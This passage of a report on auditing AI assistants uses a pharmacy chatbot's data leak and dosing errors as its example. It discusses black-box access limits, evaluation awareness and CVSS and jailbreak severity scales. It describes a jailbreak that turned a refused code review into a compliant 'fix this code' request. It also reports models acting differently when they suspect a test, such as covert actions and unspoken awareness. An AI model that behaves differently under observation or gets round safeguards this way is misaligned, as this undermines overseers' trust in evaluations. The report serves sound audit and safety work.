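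Timm and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning effort in the initial screen, and the other two models at high effort. They consider this harmless because they found no universal jailbreak for the two models run at medium effort. That is reassuring only if less reasoning makes a model easier to break, because attacks that failed the screen on those two models were never tried at high effort.

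Finally, the model may change during the test. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports scores that changed from one day to the next, and cites this as evidence that developers were adjusting their safeguards. Suppose 10 of the first 100 replies in finding B were dangerous, then 2 of the next 100. The total would be 12 of 200, or 6%, but that may not be the rate for any version that customers used. The daily control questions are meant to detect such changes.

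### What a flaw record should contain

Another person should be able to repeat the test from the record alone. These are the minimum contents, filled in for both findings:

| Entry | Finding A: data leak | Finding B: unsafe dosing advice |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | One reply that contains another test account's details | A dose above the leaflet's maximum for the child described |
| Inputs | The full message and anything sent before it | All ten questions, each in a new conversation |
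| Selection | 35 wordings tried over four hours; this one worked best | Questions written before the test, then asked again after the first dangerous replies |
| System | Time, website, account type, language, model identifier, and the pharmacy's instructions | The same, plus the leaflets in use |
| Result | 14 of 20 attempts | 12 of 200 attempts (6%; 95% interval 3.5% to 10%), with the count for each question |
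| Grading | Comparison with the invented prescription | Two pharmacists, with the number of disagreements that a third settled |
| Changes during the test | None visible in the control questions | None visible in the control questions |
| Evidence | All 20 replies and the tool's log | All 200 replies, including the safe ones |

A second auditor who follows the record for finding B may not get exactly 12 dangerous replies. With a true rate of 6%, two runs of 200 can easily differ by nine, so any result from 3 to 21 would be compatible with the original. If the pharmacy repeats the test and gets five, it has not refuted the finding.

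## What a test without internal access can and cannot show

The flaw records cover what went wrong, but most of an audit produces no violations, and the pharmacy will want to advertise that part. Suppose the assistant handled all 300 refill queries without ordering, changing or canceling anything the customer hadn't confirmed. How much this proves depends on what the auditor could see and which messages it sent.

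### Why some security clients withhold information from testers

The garden shop could choose to give its tester only a web address, which is realistic because many attackers start with no more than that. It also keeps the test independent of what the shop believes about its site. If the owner wrongly thinks an old staff login page is gone, a tester who works from the owner's list of pages may never look for it.

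A client who withholds internal access pays the tester to find out things the client already knows. The tester has perhaps a week for this, while an attacker may have months. Much security guidance, including the payment card industry's, therefore favors giving the tester network diagrams, accounts or source code, so that each hour covers more of the system. With the code, the garden shop's tester could search for every place where the site puts text typed by visitors into a database query, and be fairly sure of finding them all.

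Realism and independence matter just as much for the pharmacy's assistant, but sharing information only partly improves coverage. A programmer with the code of the order-lookup tool could find the cause of finding A, the data leak, in minutes. The pharmacy's instructions and leaflets would help the auditor choose questions. But nobody can read through the model's billions of weights and list the questions that lead to a dangerous dose. Access to the weights allows more kinds of experiment but gives much less certainty than source code does.

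### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for deeper access. It starts from the point that there are far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Tests based on these guesses have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave only when a particular pattern appears).

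An auditor also can't study the parts of the system separately, such as the model without its filters. This matters if the developer later changes a filter.

Results can mislead too, because they depend on which questions the auditor chooses, and a company that knows the questions can correct those answers and leave the rest unchanged. The pharmacy won't see the dosing questions in advance, but every question still passes through the developer's servers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that auditors need privacy from developers, just as developers need it from auditors. Without privacy for auditors, they write, outsiders can't fully trust the results or the auditor's independence.

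The remaining complaints are that these tests reveal little about why a model fails or how to fix it. The auditor can ask the assistant why it recommended a dose, but a model's explanation often doesn't match the process that produced the answer. If nobody knows the cause of a failure, the main remedy is to train the model on the failed examples, which may not remove the problem.

An auditor with the model's weights can calculate how changes to an input would affect the output and use this to search for attacks, which are often gibberish that no person would think of typing. The auditor can also retrain the model on a few examples to see whether it still has dangerous knowledge that it normally refuses to share. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. An auditor without internal access can only compare the model's answers. If a classifier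 could not tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander.

This argument is strongest when an auditor wants to show that a flaw is absent. It is weaker for finding flaws, since Casper and colleagues accept that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks on language models. They also note that researchers found several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. This shows that having some model's weights is useful, though not necessarily the audited model's. Methods for understanding a large model from the inside also remain incomplete.

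### The reply that black-box access is the necessary minimum

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare what an auditor can learn from the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture and the trained model. Only the trained model provides direct evidence about the actual system. The same data or procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, so an auditor could read everything about how the developer trained the assistant and still not know what dose it recommends. Cen and Alur liken black-box testing to crash-testing a car. Black-box testing also protects trade secrets, and an auditor can repeat the same test after the developer changes the model's design.

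Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues less than the titles of their papers suggest. Cen and Alur say that black-box access is not always sufficient, because it can't show what a developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice. They also agree that deeper access may be better for finding remedies. The main difference is that Cen and Alur think full access to the development process is often unnecessary, while Casper and colleagues want more access whenever an audit is meant to provide close scrutiny. Cen and Alur are right that outside evidence is enough for finding B, the unsafe dosing advice, because a dangerous dose is harmful whatever happened inside the model.

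Deeper access can also reduce an auditor's independence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed part of an internal Anthropic report for the research group METR. The reviewers relied on the report alone. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication but did neither, and the reviewers write that their conclusions did not change. METR agreed to this work before Anthropic announced broader access for independent evaluators. An auditor who uses an ordinary account on a public website doesn't have to give anyone a veto over publication.

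### What 300 clean attempts show

If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. To find the 95% upper bound on p, the auditor sets this probability equal to 0.05 and solves for p. The answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean attempts | 95% upper bound on the true rate | Time needed at 500 queries a day |
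|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Less than a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 6 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 60 days |

The clean refill test is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. If customers request 10,000 refills a month through the assistant, that could mean 100 unwanted changes a month. The table also shows that the auditor needs about 30,000 attempts, six times as many queries as the whole audit, to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 behavior even once.

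Cen and Alur explain why calling a clean result a "pass" is misleading. If an audit presumes that a system complies, a clean result fails to overturn that presumption but can't statistically confirm it, and a test with ten queries would probably have come out clean too. The auditor can instead presume that the violation rate is at least 1%, which 300 clean attempts are just enough to reject. This puts the burden of proof on the company and gives it a reason to allow more testing.

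The bound is too low if the attempts were not independent. If the auditor sent 15 different requests 20 times each, the correction for repeats described earlier, with an r of 0.1, reduces the 300 attempts to the equivalent of about 103 independent ones and raises the bound to about 3%. The auditor cannot estimate r from a clean result, because every reply was acceptable, and so has to take a value from another test.

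Refusals weaken a clean result too. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. It confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two of the Claude models frequently refused to engage. A refusal is weak evidence of what a model would do if it took part. If the pharmacy's assistant had declined 100 of the 300 refill requests, only 200 attempts would have tested how it handles a refill, and the bound would be 1.5%.

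### Inputs the auditor didn't think of

Even if the attempts are independent, the bound applies only to messages like the ones the auditor sent. An auditor who writes 300 refill requests will probably write mostly tidy ones. Real customers paste entire emails from their doctors, change their minds halfway through, or ask about a parent's prescription. If the assistant fails only on pasted emails and the test contains none, another 30,000 tidy requests wouldn't reveal the problem.

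A better method is to draw a random sample of past customer messages, remove the personal details and replay them through test accounts. The bound then applies to the kind of messages customers actually sent. The rules under New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which Cen and Alur use as their case study, similarly require auditors to use historical data and allow invented data only if there isn't enough. Past messages still have gaps, such as questions about a medicine the pharmacy started selling last week. The pharmacy could also leave out an embarrassing month, so the auditor should draw the sample.

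Attacks have no comparable population to sample. A hidden instruction might make up practically none of all possible inputs, yet work every time for an attacker who knew it. If none of the auditor's 400 queries with planted instructions succeeds, it would be wrong to report that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed. The auditor should instead report who tried, for how long and with which methods.

### When the model suspects a test

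An ordinary shop website handles a tester's command the same way it handles a thief's. Engineers can deliberately write software that detects a test, as Volkswagen's did to reduce its diesel cars' emissions during official checks, but an inspector who had the code could find the part that does this. A language model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it to. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

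Cen and Alur argued in 2024 that a black-box audit is certain to reflect what an AI system does in ordinary use. That no longer seems safe to assume. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs of one such test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). A model that considers the question may still decide that the situation is real, and it may behave the same way in either case. A government institute's test also probably gives a model more grounds for suspicion than a request for a refill does.

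Anthropic's own measurement is closer to what an auditor needs. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and counted the test transcripts in which awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, and criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because a reader can't tell from the percentage alone how to adjust the other results.

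Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment on how reasoning about being tested affects the behavior of OpenAI's o3. The model took covert actions in 13.2% of cases, and in 24.2% after researchers removed such reasoning. When they inserted it, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Outside auditors without internal access can't run this experiment, because it requires editing the model's reasoning as the model works. Reading the reasoning can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In Anthropic's Mythos Preview, internal probes found unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in only 0.8%. Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators need access to internal activity and to any means the developer has of suppressing the model's suspicion. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from this access,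 but its evidence supports the conclusion.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and attacked them anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A dangerous answer in the pharmacy's audit should likewise still count as a finding if the model suspected a test. Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem for clean results, especially where the model has to choose whether to help a would-be poisoner. It probably matters less for unintentional dosing errors, although a model that suspects a test may take more care.

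An auditor can make a test harder for the model to recognize by using realistic messages. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that simple classifiers could separate test prompts from real-world ones using the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. The classifiers also recognized existing safety tests, which suggests that those tests look artificial. An audit of a live website has an advantage because it uses the real instructions, tools and surroundings.

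The pharmacy could also let the auditor grade a random sample of replies to real customers, with the personal details removed. If about 6% of the replies to parents' dosing questions were dangerous, as in the test, evaluation awareness would probably not be distorting finding B much. This check needs the pharmacy's records but no access to the model's internals.

### Access between the website and the weights

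Developers can offer many kinds of access short of handing over the weights. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, without specifying what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels, which combine access to the model, information about it and time:

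- **AL1** is black-box access to several versions of the model, including one without its usual refusals. Evaluators can read the model's reasoning, switch off its filters and see its standing instructions, and they get at least 20 business days. This supports basic claims about obvious weaknesses.
- **AL2** adds the probabilities of possible words, the filters' responses and the ability to train the model on the evaluator's own data. Evaluators can estimate rates more precisely and make firmer claims about what the model could do if someone tried hard to bring it out.
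- **AL3** adds full internal activity, the filters themselves, and detailed records of training data and internal tests. It gives the best evidence about hidden abilities or deliberate underperformance. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

Charnock and colleagues match these levels to the code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative", but acknowledge that others may read the code differently. Practice has sometimes fallen well short of even AL1. For example, two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and AISI, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

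The word probabilities in AL2 could be particularly useful for detecting rare behaviors. If the assistant answered a dosing question with a single number, the auditor might see a 1-in-10,000 chance of a dangerous number after one query instead of 30,000. This works less well for long answers, because the same bad advice can be worded in many ways. Developers also have a reason to withhold the probabilities, which can reveal details of a model's design.

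The pharmacy's auditor has less access than AL1, since it can test only the public product with its filters on. This is a serious defect in an audit that measures a model's most dangerous abilities, because the filters may hide them. It matters much less in an audit of what customers encounter.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An evaluator with excellent access may still do hurried work or believe whatever the company says. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade the confidence that readers can place in an audit's conclusions. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to audits of AI developers:

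| Level | Typical access and duration | Example of a claim it supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several model versions, with filters on or off, and some internal information; a few weeks to a few months | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
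| AAL-2, moderate | Gray-box access, internal documents and staff interviews; months at least | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access and authority to examine anything; several years | The company carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
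| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, including hardware and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

An AAL-3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a high level doesn't mean that the company is safe. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with much uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026 and the higher levels in 2027 at the earliest, if enough investment followed.

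The pharmacy's audit doesn't reach AAL-1 because the auditor can't compare model versions or turn off the filters. But if the auditor drew the 300 refill requests at random from past messages, they could still report that the assistant made no unconfirmed changes during the test, and that the true rate for similar requests to this version is probably below 1%.

No number of clean queries can establish that the pharmacy's assistant *cannot* change a refill without the customer's consent, and access to the model's weights probably wouldn't either. But the refill tool is ordinary software. If the tool makes no change until the customer presses a confirmation button, a programmer can check this by reading the code, and the claim no longer depends on how the model behaves.

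## Grading how severe a flaw is

The pharmacy now has two flaw records and must decide how seriously to take each. It could call in a programmer at night, switch off a feature that customers rely on, or leave the problem until next month. Security teams usually start such decisions with a severity grade, and most use the same scale.

### How the Common Vulnerability Scoring System works

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) converts a grader's description of a vulnerability into a severity score from 0 to 10. It is owned by FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to security incidents. Anyone can use CVSS for free, but whoever publishes a score must also publish its vector, a line of abbreviations that records each choice the grader made. A reader who thinks the score is wrong can then point to the choice that caused it.

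Many organizations still use version 3.1. Its base score combines exploitability, which is how easy the attack is, with impact, which is what the attack damages. The grader picks one value for each metric, and each value has a fixed weight:

| Metric | What the grader decides | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Where the attacker has to be | Internet (N) 0.85; neighboring network (A) 0.62; local access (L) 0.55; physical contact (P) 0.2 |
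| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low (L) 0.77; high (H) 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None (N) 0.85; low (L) 0.62; high (H) 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether someone other than the attacker has to do something | None (N) 0.85; required (R) 0.62 |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How far the attack exposes data, corrupts it, or stops the system from working | High (H) 0.56; low (L) 0.22; none (N) 0 |

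Another metric, scope (S), records whether the attack can do damage beyond the part of the system that contains the flaw. If it can't, the formula is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

Base score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place

If the impact is zero, the base score is zero, however easy the attack is. The easiest possible attack scores 9.8 if it does high damage of all three kinds. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 count as low, from 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, from 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and higher scores as critical.

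### The score for finding A

Finding A, the data leak, starts when someone pastes text into the conversation. If the grader assumes that an attacker wrote the text and an unsuspecting customer pasted it, the vector is AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N, where S:U means that the damage stays within one part of the system.

- Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835.
- Impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595.
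- The sum is 6.430, which rounds up to 6.5, a medium score.

Another grader might object that attackers can paste the text themselves, as the auditor did. User interaction then changes to "none" and the score rises to 7.5, which is high. The garden shop's database flaw gets the same score if a stranger can read orders but not change them. Yet another grader might add that the attacker needs a customer account, so the privileges required are low instead of none. That brings the score back to 6.5, because needing low privileges carries the same weight as needing user interaction.

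Graders also disagree in this way about ordinary software, and the vectors make it easy to see where they differ. Finding A fits the scale reasonably well because the underlying problem is a missing check in the order-lookup tool.

### The score for finding B

When the assistant recommends a dangerous dose, it doesn't expose anyone's data, alter a stored record or take the website down. All three impact metrics are "none", so finding B scores 0.0.

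A grader who finds this absurd can avoid it only by treating the wrong dose as an integrity impact, since FIRST's definition of integrity includes the truthfulness of information. If the grader enters a low integrity impact and the easiest value for each exploitability metric, exploitability is 3.887, impact is 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.412, and the score is 5.3. With a high integrity impact, the score would be 7.5. Finding B can therefore score anywhere from zero to "high", depending on how broadly the grader interprets "integrity".

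The exploitability metrics also fit poorly. The user interaction metric covers action by someone other than the attacker, but finding B has no attacker. If the parent who asks the question counts as that other person, the score drops from 5.3 to 4.3.

The 5.3 is also hard to interpret. The garden shop would get the same score for a flaw that let strangers change the opening hours on its website. The score would be the same if the assistant gave dangerous doses in 60% of its replies instead of 6%, unless the grader used the rate to choose between the two values for attack complexity. It would also be the same whether the shop had ten customers or a million.

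CVSS captures the technical characteristics of vulnerabilities, as FIRST designed it to. The 0.0 score for B fairly reflects that an attacker gains nothing from it. But a manager who sorts the audit's findings by score would put the one about a child's overdose at the bottom of the list.

### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST's specification for version 4.0 of the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* defines four groups of metrics: base, threat, environmental and supplemental. The threat group covers whether attackers are already using the flaw, and the environmental group lets an organization adjust the score to its own circumstances.

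Version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) adds a base metric called attack requirements, which covers conditions such as a race condition that an attacker may need many tries to exploit. A prompt injection that works in 14 of 20 attempts arguably belongs here too. Version 4.0 also separates damage to the flawed system from damage to other systems, and distinguishes attacks that only require the victim to use the product normally from those that require the victim to take a particular step.

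FIRST also replaced the formula. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the developers sorted about 15 million possible vectors into 270 sets and used experts' comparisons to rank the sets from least to most severe. Experts then chose where each severity band should begin, so that "high" would mean roughly what it had meant in version 3. The old formula also rested on judgment, but its precise-looking constants made that harder to see than it is in the new method.

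The most useful addition for finding B is a way to record danger to people. A supplier can note in the supplemental group that an attack could injure someone, but this doesn't affect the score. A customer organization can change the score by entering a safety impact in the environmental group. The pharmacy could therefore give finding B a score above zero without stretching the meaning of integrity. It would still have to describe a parent's question as an attack, and the score would still not depend on how many parents ask.

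### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, an argument over a jailbreak took a leading AI model offline for almost three weeks. At the time, no common scale existed for rating how severe a jailbreak was.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took part in a meeting with White House officials, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, which relays *Wall Street Journal* reporting. On June 12, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States.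 Anthropic couldn't immediately check its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic and the administration described the same report very differently. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes Anthropic's description of "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" supported only by "verbal evidence". The administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Neither description indicates how much harm the jailbreak could do.

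#### Anthropic's tests and the outside review

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 identified some software vulnerabilities with the method from the report and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the method had exposed only routine defensive work, which its filters block as a precaution.

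This is good evidence that the report contained nothing new to attackers, but Anthropic's post doesn't give success rates. If Fable 5 found a flaw in nine of ten attempts and a weaker model in one of ten, both "could" find it, but an attacker would prefer Fable 5. Finding a flaw is also easier for a model that is given the right piece of code than for one that has to search a whole program.

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, reviewed a copy of the findings that Anthropic had given her. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes her account. The researchers took open-source code with known vulnerabilities, plus new code with planted ones, and asked Fable 5 to "review the code for security issues". It refused. They then asked it to "fix this code", and it complied. A manual process then turned the output into scripts that test the repairs.

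Moussouris told *The Atlantic*, in a passage Willison also quotes, that this was "the model working as intended" for defense, and said that Anthropic wasn't paying her. Her account differs slightly from Anthropic's, which credits the model with the code that demonstrated an exploit, while she describes people doing a good part of the work. The difference matters for severity because a jailbreak is less useful to an amateur if it needs an expert to finish the work.

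Alex Stamos, who later reviewed Cathedral's report on Anthropic, organized an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. Stamos had talked to technical staff involved in the dispute and said the findings did not seem unique to Anthropic's models. The signers worried that developers would remove abilities that defenders need. Fixing a flaw requires knowing what it is, so it is hard to stop a model from finding flaws without also making it worse at fixing them.

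#### The case for the government's caution

The government had reasons to worry whether or not the Amazon report was alarming in itself. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. A flaw in those safeguards three days after release might have led to much more than the first report showed, and nobody outside Anthropic could easily check.

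There was also some evidence that the safeguards could fail. CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. CNAS also reports that officials had heard of jailbreaks from several companies besides Amazon, and that Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

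Anthropic's published rules support the government's case a little more. In a post that accompanied Fable 5's return, Anthropic lists exploit development as a "high-risk" use that its filters should block, even though security professionals do it every day. The one demonstration in the Amazon report may have been harmless, but it seems to fall into that category.

The response still seems out of proportion to the public evidence. The order cut off many legitimate users, including the defenders it was meant to help, over a method whose results weaker models could reproduce. The government could have asked for comparisons with weaker models first, perhaps with a short suspension while Anthropic ran them.

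Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added a filter aimed at the reported method, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce. According to CyberScoop, former Commerce official Christopher Padilla wrote on LinkedIn that the administration's AI policy showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

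A common scale could have given both sides a specific question to test in the first few days, namely whether other models could do the same things. Instead, they argued about whether the word "jailbreak" was frightening. Even with a common scale, they would still have been uncertain about what else the method might unlock.

### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic drafted such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels. CJS-0 is for information only, and CJS-1 to CJS-4 have the same names as the CVSS bands, from low to critical. Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below it. Graders score a jailbreak on four axes:

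| Axis | Scores high when | Scores low when |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output is at an expert's level, or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences | Other widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | One prompt works on the first or second try | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries |
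| Discoverability | The technique is already public or very easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking and ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models, so a jailbreak might help even expert hackers but take a very patient prompter to operate. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who has to sort the good answers from the bad is supplying the expertise that the model was supposed to provide. An auditor's success rate therefore counts toward severity on this scale, though not in CVSS 3.1.

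The grader adds the four scores, and the sum determines the initial level. If each point stands for a constant multiple of danger, adding points multiplies the dangers. That is a sensible way to combine how much harm a technique can do with how likely someone is to use it. This is a rough justification at best, because Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic only "in spirit".

A score of zero for capability gain ends the grading at CJS-0, whatever the other scores would have been. Similarly, CVSS gives a vulnerability with no impact a score of 0.0.

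Graders can raise the initial level if the sum understates the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single output dangerous enough by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to repair, and a combination with other open findings that makes each of them worse. Some discretion seems necessary, because a technique that works only once can still reveal a flaw in very widely used software.

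#### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own commands on a huge number of servers. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model into finding the flaw.

If this had happened in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw, the capability gain would have been large. It would also have been a good example of a single output that justifies raising the level. Today, the capability gain would be zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the grade would be CJS-0 even though the model would have done the same thing.

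Log4Shell's CVSS base score is still 10.0, as it was in 2021. CVSS measures the severity of the software flaw, while CJS measures how much the model helps someone find it.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives two more of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that disables a model's safety behavior across many kinds of attack is CJS-4. A harmless SQL injection example from common tutorials is CJS-0, so a jailbreak that got a model to write the garden shop's database command would probably rate low.

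#### The Amazon report on this scale

If Anthropic's tests are right, the method in the Amazon report provides no capability gain and scores CJS-0, so the grader would never reach the other three axes. Yet "fix this code" is about as easy to use as a prompt can be, and it would get the top score for discoverability because Moussouris described it in public.

Anthropic wrote this scale after the dispute, and applying its first rule settles the dispute in Anthropic's favor. That is a reason for suspicion, but there is a good argument for the rule. An attacker who can already get the same result from a free tool gains nothing from a jailbreak, and Stamos had made much the same point without using the scale. A better test of the scale will be a case where the developer dislikes the result.

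### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal and other scales

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a CVSS-style rating in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) lists three criteria: capability gain, scope, and how easy the jailbreak is to deploy. These closely match the first three of Anthropic's axes, so the Forum appears to have kept the core of the earlier proposal.

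Discoverability is not one of the three factors, although it could be part of ease of deployment. There is a case for leaving it out of the main grade, because a secret technique can become public overnight, which would raise the grade even though neither the model nor the technique had changed. CVSS keeps changeable facts like this in a separate group. But a developer with ten jailbreaks to fix would sensibly start with the one already on social media.

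In June, CNAS had suggested that the US government use a different set of axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality resembles breadth, unlocks resembles capability gain, and diffusion covers how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. Depth, which has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's scale, separates a jailbreak that works for one question and answer from one that holds through a long conversation or agent task. The distinction is useful because an attacker gains much less from a single forbidden paragraph than from an agent that keeps working for hours. CNAS also wants the government to reproduce each jailbreak itself and test it on other companies' models, which would have settled much of the argument over Fable 5.

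Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a broader project, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System from OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common security risks. The system, now at version 0.8, covers data poisoning and misaligned agents as well as jailbreaks. It begins with the risks of AI agents and calculates a score from severity and exploitability factors. Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems uses words instead of numbers, and grades prompt injection largely by what it lets an attacker do to another user. Finding A would fit either scheme, but Finding B would be hard to grade under both because they measure security impact.

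The same article makes the best general criticism of jailbreak severity scales: they leave out where the model is running. The same technique might make a shop's chatbot say something rude but let an agent with access to a power company's servers do real damage. CVSS has environmental metrics to account for this difference, but most organizations never fill them in. The article recommends OWASP's project as the natural home for a common standard, which calls for a little caution because its author is a founding member of that project.

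Security teams have also learned not to base decisions on severity scores alone. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, recently stopped basing its repair orders to federal agencies on CVSS scores, according to Resilient Cyber. It now uses a decision tree that considers, among other things, whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw and whether they can automate the attack. Another system estimates the probability that someone will exploit a vulnerability within 30 days. Neither has an equivalent for model behavior yet, mainly because nobody has comparable records of which jailbreaks criminals use.

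### The moving baseline

Capability gain is measured against a baseline. Anthropic's baseline is whatever tools attackers can already get, which changes every time a company releases a model. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question. The November proposal still grades capability gain, so it needs a baseline.

A grade needs at least a date and a list of the tools the grader compared. It should also give each tool's success rate on the same tasks, with the same number of attempts. "CJS-1" alone could mean different things in June and December. A developer that encounters the same jailbreak six months later should grade it again.

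The baseline also creates a problem that no single grader can fix. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models and someone jailbreaks all five. Each company can truthfully report that its jailbreak adds little, because attackers could use any of the other four models. All five flaws then look minor, although together they give criminals an ability they would otherwise lack. Each grade is accurate if only that company repairs its model, but it is a poor guide to what the industry should do.

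One remedy would be to give each flaw two grades. The first would measure how much the flaw adds to everything attackers can already get, so that a company could judge how urgent the repair is. The second would measure how much it adds to the tools attackers would have without any jailbroken model, so that a government could judge how much the whole group of flaws matters. Two grades would take more work, and the second baseline is partly imaginary if an openly released model already has the ability, since nobody can recall that model. But this approach would at least stop companies from citing each other's failures as a reason to do nothing.

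### Who decides the grade

The developer that receives a report usually grades its severity. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave and his coauthors complain that outsiders can't see the rubrics developers use, and they want developers to publish them. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. He and his coauthors write that even with those contacts, companies listen but "contest severity", set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act.

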